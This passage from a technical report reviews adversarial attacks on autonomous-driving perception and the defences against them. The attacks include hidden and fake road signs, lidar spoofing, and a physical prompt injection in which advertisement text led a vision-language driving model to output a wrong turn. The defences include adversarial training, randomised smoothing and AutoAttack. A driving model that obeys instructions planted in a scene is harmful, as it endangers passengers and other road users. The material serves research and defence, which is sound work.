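Past success on other models was a poor guide to which attacks would work. The method by Jia and colleagues had the best reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars. Eykholt's method had a reported rate of only 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. A version of Zhao's method was the only other attack that succeeded. Wang and colleagues don't know why Car 2 was so vulnerable. They suggest its maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or still been using an older design.

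With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight. But if many of the 30 attacks had worked half the time, some should have succeeded once or twice, and none did. So these attacks probably worked either consistently or hardly at all under the test conditions.

The study's claim to represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is much weaker. That figure counts every vehicle sold by the five brands on the list, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. A carmaker may use different cameras and software in different models.

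The university's publicity was also more alarming than the results. UC Irvine (2025) announced that cheap attacks could make signs undetectable to some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others, with consequences such as speeding and emergency braking. On the commercial cars, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs, and they judged success by what the car displayed. They did not test whether a car would run a stop sign or brake for a fake one.

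### Why a fake sign needs to work only once

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues discovered that three of the cars stored signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there, and dropped it from memory only after passing that place. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

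This memory makes it harder to hide a sign. If the car recognises the sign even once during its approach, it will remember it, so the attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. The opposite is true of a fake sign, which the car will remember after a single mistake. Suppose that a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign at each moment with a probability of 90% succeeds overall with a probability of

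0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

A fake sign that fools the car with a probability of only 10% at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate, fᵢ, in each. If the car detects signs from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign in memory, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. Each stretch therefore contains k = d/(nvt) of them, and

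hiding succeeds with probability f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ,

a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ.

They applied the hiding formula to outdoor measurements of the three attacks on research models, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second. The table compares the average success rate in individual frames with the estimate for a whole approach. "Same model" means the attacker computed the pattern on the model under test, and "other models" gives the average for six others.

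| Hiding attack | Same model, single frames | Same model, whole approach | Other models, single frames | Other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Eykholt's pattern, tested on the model it was computed for, hid the sign in almost every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers what it detected in earlier frames would almost certainly recognise the sign in that closer stretch. Averaging the results over all distances conceals this weakness in the attack.

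Zhao and colleagues had also designed a fake stop sign. It was only about a third as successful as their hiding attack in single frames on the model it was computed for. But Wang and colleagues estimate that over a car's whole approach, the fake sign would succeed 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other models, the estimates are 64.2% and 12.4%. The memory also reduces the value of improving a fake sign. One refinement raised the share of frames fooled from under 70% to over 80%, but the estimated success rate over a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

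The formulas treat each chance as independent, which exaggerates the difference between hiding and faking. Images taken a fraction of a second apart look similar, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next. If the ten chances in the example always had the same result, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and the fake sign 10%. The success rates in a real approach lie between these figures and those the formulas give.

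Memory also can't explain the results on the commercial cars. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without such a memory for stop signs, while Car 2, the only car that any attack fooled, had one. On Car 1, at least, the attacks must have failed for another reason, perhaps because its detector was too different from the ones used to compute the patterns.

The low test speed may have helped the cars that had a memory. A car travelling at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, while one at 30 mph takes about four. If the car gets one independent chance per second to detect the sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time would keep it hidden throughout about 10% of the slow approaches and 66% of the faster ones. The 6.67% figure may understate the risk at normal speeds, though motion blur could also spoil a pattern that works at 5 mph.

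### Fake signs since late 2025

A later study by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the easier attack on real cars. They used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but that detectors recognise as signs. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts the image so that a detector identifies it as the chosen sign, and applies a separate penalty to telltale features such as the word "STOP". The attacker doesn't need to touch a real sign and could put the image on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

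Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past 60-centimetre posters, ten times for each arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a children-crossing sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs. The researchers moved each car away between runs to clear its memory of the previous one. The result fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, though the two studies used different methods and may have used different cars.

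On the real cars, they again measured only the dashboard display. They used a simulator to test whether a car would stop for a poster that imitated a stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs for the DiffSign poster and in none for three older kinds of fake sign. An older poster by Zhao and colleagues worked only within about 15 metres, which left the system too little time to react. A car can therefore recognise a false sign without acting on it, and the simulation doesn't show how either commercial car would have responded.

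People noticed that the posters were unusual. In a survey of 121 people, only 41% thought they were likely to see a DiffSign image in daily life. That was higher than the 12% to 18% for most of the older attacks, but too low to support a claim that the posters would go unnoticed. Only 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so most people would not mistake it for a traffic sign.

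Lighting also affected how often the false stop sign worked. In outdoor video, a research detector detected it in 85.4% of frames on a sunny day but 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in any light. Ma and colleagues argue that even the night-time rate would be enough to fool a car that keeps detected signs in memory.

Other researchers are trying to make alterations to genuine signs less conspicuous. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the pattern around the edge of a sign and left the number or symbol clear, because drivers look there first. They report success rates of up to 90%, but they attacked research classifiers. For their physical test, they printed altered signs and recorded them from different distances and angles.

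Their attack makes a model mistake one sign for another, so the effect of the car's memory would depend on which reading it keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if the car keeps the first reading, the attack must work from far away. If a speed-limit display uses the latest reading, the attack must work close up.

### False echoes in lidar

A lidar can't easily distinguish its own returning light from a similar pulse sent by another device. An attacker who sends a pulse at the right moment can create a point where there is no object. Delaying the pulse by ten billionths of a second makes the point appear 1.5 metres farther away. To hide an object, the attacker sends rapid pulses while the lidar scans towards it, so that the sensor doesn't record the true echoes.

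The equipment for these attacks has improved quickly. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2020 study needed 140 false points to show that the attack was feasible, and that later equipment could produce 4,200. With that many, attackers made two older detectors report a false object 51% to 98% of the time. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the most advanced attack could alter 99% of the points across an 83-degree view.

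Much of the early work didn't apply to newer cars. *WIP* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had tested only one lidar, the VLP-16, and had ignored the defences in later models. One such defence is *pulse fingerprinting*, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and rejects light that lacks it. Researchers had also mostly attacked vehicles that were stationary or moving very slowly, because it is hard to keep a laser aimed at a small sensor on a moving car.

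Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They built a system that finds a moving car's lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it, and they designed a removal attack that works even against some sensors with fingerprinting. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector and about 90% of points in a 60-degree sector. A fake wall of 1,000 points was enough to trigger emergency braking.

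These measurements used real lasers and sensors, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation, but the conditions were far from those of an ordinary road. For the removal test with a vehicle running driving software, Sato and colleagues kept the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage, used a private road at night, and had a licensed driver in the vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine modern detectors on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving data, after adding simulated attacks. Each fake vehicle contained 100 to 1,000 points copied from a real one, and the simulation removed any points that a nearer object would have blocked. Each attack lasted about three seconds and was followed by three seconds of normal data.

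The detectors that did best on ordinary data were better at finding hidden vehicles but worse at rejecting fake ones. When the fake vehicle stood still and contained the most points, CenterPoint, the weakest of the nine on ordinary data, accepted it 32% of the time. PTT and MSF-8f, two of the strongest, accepted it 50% and 54% of the time. When an attack removed about 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector, CenterPoint missed the target 77% of the time and PTT missed it 50% of the time.

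Detectors may accept fake vehicles because of a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy the lidar points of real vehicles and paste them into other scenes, often in ways a real scan could not produce. Attackers do something similar, so the detector may learn to accept pasted vehicles. Zhang and colleagues found indirect support for this when they gave one detector an early form of memory, which improved its ordinary accuracy but usually made it accept slightly more fake vehicles. They didn't retrain the detectors without pasted vehicles, which would be a more direct test.

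Combining lidar with a camera didn't solve the problem in this benchmark. LoGoNet, a detector that uses both, classified 37% of the fake vehicles as real in the hardest stationary test. It also missed every target vehicle when the attack removed all the lidar points in a 20-degree sector, even though the vehicles were still visible in the camera images. But the benchmark counts a vehicle as missed unless the detector's box overlaps its true position by at least 70%. LoGoNet may have detected some of the vehicles but placed them at the wrong distance, in which case a real car might still have slowed down.

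Unlike the sign-recognition systems, the lidar detectors relied little on past data. One of them combined the latest scan with the three before it. After an attack had removed points from all four, it missed the target about 90% of the time. Once it received one clean scan, the miss rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three scans were still corrupted. An attacker would therefore have to keep interfering with the sensor, whereas a fake speed limit may need to appear only for a moment.

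Lidar attacks can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position. Some systems make this estimate by matching the latest point cloud to a map or to earlier scans, and false points can make the two align incorrectly. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of nearly 100% in real-world trials against three programs that use this method. The experimenters used a VLP-16 lidar on a small rig resembling a mobile robot, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a car that also used satellite positioning and cameras.

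### Words that a driving model can read

Some experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and responds in words or commands. It can follow unusual road signs outside any fixed list of classes, but it may also treat the words in an advertisement as instructions. *Physical prompt injection* means placing text in a scene to influence such a model. *CHAI* (2025) uses the term "command hijacking" for attacks on machines that act in the physical world.

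Zhang and colleagues' false vehicles had to fit the geometry of a laser scan, but an attack that uses written words may require only a printer. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited photographs of real streets and gave a model six camera views and a user's instruction. In one scene, the words in an advertisement led the model to output a right turn when the correct action was to keep driving.

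Telling the model to ignore all writing would be unsafe. In another test, the user told the model to drive forward in a scene with a "Road Closed" sign. The same unprotected model that had obeyed the advertisement ignored this sign and drove on. The researchers' proposed protection checks whether text is relevant and agrees with the rest of the scene. With this protection, the model kept driving in the advertisement test. In a similar test with a drone, it rejected misleading text about a landing site because there were people on the roof.

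These are individual examples with edited images, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen. No vehicle moved, and a working car might have other software to block an illegal or dangerous turn. The attack also doesn't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the change is large, people can read it and it requires no calculation. Testing a model within a perturbation budget, which limits only the size of a change, would not measure how well the model resists this attack.

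### Evidence of malicious use

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, and none is a confirmed case of someone using an altered sign, a projection or a false lidar signal to harm people on a public road. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a driver may not notice when the dashboard fails to show a stop sign, and may blame a fault in the car if it brakes for no obvious reason.

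In 2023, activists in San Francisco used a cruder method, stopping robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited the cars' cautious response to obstacles and required no computation. It was a real-world manipulation, but it doesn't show that anyone outside research has used adversarial patterns.

Reports of strange behaviour by cars are also poor evidence of an attack. A camera might read a number on the back of a lorry as a speed limit, the same mistake a DiffSign poster causes, though nobody intended it. Graffiti may make a stop sign unreadable even if the vandal never thought about automated cars. The AI Incident Database can add to the confusion because it includes coverage of the 2017 sticker research alongside reports of actual harm.

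To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the car's sensor data and either the altered object or a recording of the false signal. The sensor data would show whether the car misread the object, and a test with the object removed could show whether the object caused the error. The investigator would also need evidence of intent to tell an attack from vandalism.

Attacks may be rare because most saboteurs have easier options. Someone who wants traffic to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, which works on human drivers and on every make of car. A computed pattern works only on some systems, as the tests on four cars showed. Its main advantage is that human drivers can still read the sign, so they have less reason to report it. That would matter most to an attacker who wanted to harm the users of one system with a pattern that stayed up for a long time.

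## Training image models to resist attack, and testing whether they do

Carmakers can't control what strangers put beside a road, so many researchers have tried to make the image model harder to fool. The method with the best record is *adversarial training*, which trains a model on images that an attack has altered. In 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that issues warnings about software flaws, described it as the only well-tested defence against adversarial examples, but added that attackers might still fool a model trained this way.

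### Training on the worst permitted change

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max J(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is the formula given earlier for a developer who expects an attack, with a limit of ε on the change to each pixel value. It puts one problem inside another. The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the developer's, to choose weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Mądry and colleagues turned this into a routine that most later work follows:

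1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Start each image at a random point within the budget and attack the current network with several steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Compute the network's loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Take the next batch and compute a new attack, because the weights have changed.

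If a developer skipped the last step and reused old altered images, the network would resist an outdated attack. This probably happened with the credit models trained on Lending Club loans.

The earlier invented example, with one large but noisy pattern and one small but consistent pattern, shows how adversarial training changes a classifier. The best ordinary linear classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but only 7.6% of the time if an attacker can shift both patterns by 0.2. Under that attack the small pattern points to the wrong class on average, so adversarial training gives it no weight. The resulting classifier is right 84% of the time on unaltered cases and 79% of the time under attack.

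Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result depends on the strength of the attack in step 2. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against the single-step fast gradient sign method. It correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered photographs and 95.1% of those altered by the single-step attack, but none of those altered by a multi-step attack. The network had learned to recognise the single-step changes instead of ignoring them.

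Training against a stronger attack takes more computing. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as ordinary training. Each attack step takes roughly two-thirds of the work of a training step, since it doesn't need gradients for the weights, so ten of them add the work of nearly seven training steps. This version of the method then trains on both the original and the altered image.

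### The most robust models

Researchers compare their models on RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public leaderboard that tests every model with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leading results. On CIFAR-10, where the attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the top model classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4/255 and the top model classifies 62.12% correctly.

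Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that tested road signs on commercial cars, report a higher figure for ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their largest network, trained with a method they call AdvXL, correctly classified 71.0% of 5,000 photographs under the same attack and budget.

These are large gains over an undefended network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 AutoAttack can reduce to 0%. But an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of images. If the attacker can choose among ten unrelated images, the chance that at least one can be altered to fool the model is 1 − 0.7528¹⁰, or 94%.

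### What robust models lose on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 robust models in four sections of the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss of clean accuracy against a similar ordinary network |
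|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first row misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. On ImageNet, the most robust model misclassifies more than twice as many unaltered images as the best ordinary one.

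Adversarial training explains only part of that difference, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or much more training data. The last column is meant to remove the effect of design. It gives the average difference between each robust model in that section and an ordinary network of the same or a similar type. For about half of the robust models, Bunzel could find only a similar network. Exact matches alone still give average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, so the loss doesn't depend on the looser matches.

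The loss of clean accuracy also varies with the method. Under the 8/255 budget, the smallest loss relative to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 4.27 points, for a system that mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the AdvXL network had 83.9% clean accuracy, 7.1 points below the best ordinary model, while the leaderboard's most robust model was 12.2 points below it. AdvXL's accuracy was also above the 82.6% median for ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison.

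Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an operator counts all mistakes equally and must choose between the two CIFAR-10 models in the first row. If a share p of images come from an attacker who always fools the ordinary model, the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

75.3 × p > 5.9 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 7.3%. With the two ImageNet models, it would have to be above 16%. Few systems face attacks that often. But if a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about one image in 1,300. This is the kind of calculation behind the argument by Raff and colleagues that most companies don't need robust models.

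### How far more data and computing could go

More training images and larger networks improve robustness, but the gains are expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Some versions of the formula also account for the quality of the synthetic images, since poor ones limit how much extra data helps.

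The formula helped the researchers divide their computing better between network size and data. Earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their datasets. One of the new networks had less than a third as many weights as the previous best, needed about the same amount of computing to train, and was almost one percentage point more robust. A larger one reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

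The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact limit is very uncertain. But the conclusion that developers can't solve the problem just by making everything bigger doesn't depend on the exact limit.

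A small test on people suggests why there might be a limit. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify the altered versions and got about 64% right on average. If they had got all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, because the attack had in effect drawn something else over the object, such as a recognisable bird over a deer. The label "bird" is then arguably right, though the benchmark counts it as wrong. Leaving out these images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

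Some of the network's shortfall from a perfect score therefore comes from a flaw in the test, but the network scores about 17 points below people whether or not those images are counted. The comparison favours people, because the attack used the network's gradients and nobody can compute an attack on a person's eyesight in the same way. The human scores also come from only three members of the research team, which is too few to establish a limit for people in general.

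On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found no sign of levelling off. They reduced the computing AdvXL needed by doing most of the training on small images with one- or two-step attacks, then finishing briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. In their main comparison, the largest run used about 50 times as much computing as the smallest. Accuracy against a 20-step attack rose from 53.0% to 68.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.3%.

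A larger network alone helped less. With the standard 1.3 million training photographs, the largest network was no more robust than the second largest, but it was more robust when both were trained on about 13 million. This result is compatible with a limit on CIFAR-10, because the attack budget on ImageNet is half as large and the networks started further below any plausible ceiling. It also shows that developers can improve clean and robust accuracy together by using larger networks and more data, although improving one usually reduces the other in a given network.

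### A guarantee from random noise

The scores so far record how a model did against known attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A *certified defence* instead comes with a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the model's answer. The most widely used one for large images is *randomised smoothing*, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact guarantee in 2019. It turns an ordinary classifier into a vote:

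1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy.
3. Report the class that wins the most votes.
4. If the leading class would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, guarantee the answer for any change with a straight-line length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A normal variable has probability p of falling less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16, where pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

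The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little. Suppose the leading class wins 99% of the votes. The attacker can succeed with the smallest change if the other 1% of copies all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the change. That boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. Until the attacker has moved the centre that far, more than half of the copies are still on the original side, and the leading class still wins.

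A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. An ImageNet network typically takes an image 224 pixels square, or 150,528 values. If a change of length 1.16 is spread evenly over them, each value changes by 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The leaderboard lets an attacker change every value by up to four steps, which is a straight-line distance of up to about 6.1. To guarantee that distance with the same noise, the leading class could lose no more than about one vote in 10³³.

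No developer could confirm a share like that by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a developer can claim with 99.9% confidence only that the leading class would win at least 99.993% of votes, which gives a radius of about 1.9. More noise would give a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported that their ImageNet classifier was both correct and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

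The guarantee also means only that small changes to the image won't change the answer. If a smoothed classifier misreads an unaltered stop sign as a speed limit sign with 99% of the votes, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer. And a car would have little time to classify thousands of copies of each camera frame.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most proposed defences have neither been proven to work nor been shown to withstand other people's attacks. Many seemed to work because they blocked the calculation an attack uses to find inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still existed.

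A developer can accidentally make a vulnerable network pass a security test. Suppose a network distinguishes two signs, and the correct one leads by 4 on the log-odds scale. The network gives the wrong sign a probability of 1.8%, and the gradient of the loss, which is proportional to that probability, is easy to compute. If the developer multiplies all the network's final scores by 100, every image keeps its label, so the same altered images still fool the network. But the lead is now 400, and the probability of the wrong sign is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow and the network appears secure. An attacker who notices the problem can divide the scores by 100 to recover the gradient.

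This is roughly what happened with *defensive distillation*, an early defence whose training method greatly enlarged a network's final scores. Its inventors reported that attacks almost always failed. Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2016 with attacks that used the scores before the network converted them to probabilities.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of those completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on hidden gradients. The table lists the main ways of hiding a gradient and how an attacker can recover it.

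| How the defence hides the gradient | Why a standard attack fails | What the attacker does instead |
|---|---|---|
| It rounds pixel values or otherwise processes the image in jumps | The output doesn't change for small steps, so the gradient is zero | Runs the real defence forwards, but pretends that the rounding is a smooth function when computing the gradient |
| It changes the image or the network at random | Each gradient suits only one random version | Averages the gradient over many random versions |
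| It produces extreme scores or passes the image through very many steps | The gradient becomes too small or too large to use | Uses the scores before conversion to probabilities, or rewrites the calculation |

They also described checks that a developer can run for warning signs. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one without that knowledge. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, so a test in which the model still resists the attack must be faulty.

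Researchers responded by testing their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which they designed to beat the particular defence being tested. Suppose a developer adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, and it catches 99% of ordinary adversarial examples. That figure applies to attackers who don't know about the detector. An attacker who does know can search for an image that both fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

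In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues checked whether such tests had solved the problem. They chose 13 recently published defences, most of which the developers had tried to test with adaptive attacks, and got past all of them. The developers had often adjusted a standard attack without targeting the part that made their defence work. They also had little reason to keep searching once their own attack had failed, while outsiders stood to gain from finding a weakness.

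### A standard attack

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert work, and two teams may design attacks of different strength, so their results are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a common minimum. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model survives all four:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step sizes.
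- Another version uses a different loss, which doesn't change if a network multiplies all its scores by 100, and aims for particular wrong labels.
- The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, as DeepFool does.
- The last tries random coloured squares and uses only the model's scores, so it still works when the gradient is hidden.

A late-2020 edition of the RobustBench leaderboard shows how much difference such a test can make. Four published defences, two of them from major conferences, had clean accuracies of 89% to 94% on CIFAR-10 but robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%. The undefended network in the same list had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the defences gave almost no protection against this attack.

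Adversarially trained models are usually only slightly less accurate under AutoAttack than under a gradient attack. For four robust ImageNet classifiers, Reznik and colleagues' figures show a drop of 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points from a 100-step gradient attack to AutoAttack. A much larger drop would suggest that the model's gradients were masked.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and its designers couldn't plan for every defence. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run a search before giving each answer. It also accepts results from stronger attacks on individual models. Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the main test in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate an addition to adversarially trained networks, and reports better robustness with a modest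 loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

### Changes outside the budget

A high score on the leaderboard reflects resistance only to changes within a set limit, which on CIFAR-10 is about 3% of the range for each pixel value. A white sticker on a dark part of a sign can change a value by nearly the whole range, about 30 times the limit. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes values by as much wherever black meets white, although nobody would notice the shift.

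The guarantee from randomised smoothing doesn't cover stickers either. Suppose a sticker covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and changes each of the square's 7,500 colour values by 0.5. The straight-line length of that change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the guaranteed radius of 1.16.

Training against one kind of change gives some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained their AdvXL networks only against small changes to every value, then tested them against changes that could add up to at most 75. Within that limit, an attacker could turn 25 pixels from black to white or spread the change more widely. The largest network's accuracy fell to 46.7%, from 71.0% under the limit it had trained for. The best earlier model in their comparison got 33.8%, so larger-scale training had improved resistance to an attack that it didn't include.

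In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models without limiting how much an attack could change the pixels. They covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns, pasted in other objects, added blur and other damage, and used artistic versions of familiar things. None of these attacks used a model's gradients. On average across these attacks, the share of correctly classified images that an attack could make a model misclassify fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. The training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and by their formula, an increase of that size would lower the share only from about 36% to 23%.

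A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The lowest rate, 10.3%, came from a model trained on carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did nearly as well.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three copies of an ordinary network on photographs covered with the geometric patterns. The networks could then handle patterns of different shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six people shown similar images averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. A model trained against black and yellow stickers may therefore still fail on green ones.

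Changing only an image's colours can fool a model. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs, without changing their brightness, cut some networks' accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. Reznik and colleagues give a general reason for such failures. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images very close to natural photographs, but doesn't directly teach it to classify images further away.

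Robust accuracy on single images is also a poor guide to how a car will behave, since some cars store signs they detected earlier. Developers can train a model against the changes they expect, such as stickers or rotation, but they can't anticipate everything a person might put on a sign. Each type of change they add to the training also takes more computing and may lower clean accuracy further.

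### Whether the field is making progress

The strongest evidence for steady progress comes from CIFAR-10, where researchers have kept the images, the attack and the limit on how much it can change each image the same. Under AutoAttack, the network that Mądry and colleagues published gets 44.04% of images right. The best model in late 2020 got 65.87%, and the current best model gets 75.28%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 87.14% for the first of these models to 93.6% for the last. AutoAttack has also made it much harder to publish a defence that merely hides its gradients.

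Progress has slowed, though, from a gain of 22 points in about three years to a gain of 9 points in about four. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to Bunzel, who studied it in July 2026. That may mean researchers have lost interest in the benchmark rather than run out of ideas.

Javier Rando and colleagues are much more pessimistic in a 2025 paper now titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They point out that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to pixels, and that weak testing has often held it back. Researchers have since moved on to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Rando and colleagues argue that the new problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

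On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if it keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value and changes the model's label from "dog" to something else. Anyone can check both conditions. But someone testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice has to decide what counts as dangerous, how much detail is too much, and which ways of asking to include. Two teams may decide differently and report success rates that can't be compared. The driving models that obey words on an advertisement are hard to test for the same reason.

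Some of this difficulty was always there. The pixel budget made the CIFAR-10 problem easy to define because it excluded stickers, rotation and colour changes, yet it still allowed hundreds of images that people couldn't label correctly. The precise definition helped researchers measure progress, but on a problem that few real attackers have. Rando and colleagues are therefore persuasive about measurement, but their evidence is weaker for the claim that there has been no progress at all, since researchers can improve defences without being able to measure by how much.

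How much the CIFAR-10 results matter depends on why someone is testing a model. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). One is to measure how far machines still are from people, who are hardly ever confused by tiny changes to a picture. For that purpose, the pixel budget is useful even if no attacker would keep to it, and the rise from 44% to 75% is a real achievement. Another is to protect a system from attackers. A carmaker with that aim first has to find out what a vandal can do to a sign, which a leaderboard doesn't show.

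## Designing scores of people that are harder to game

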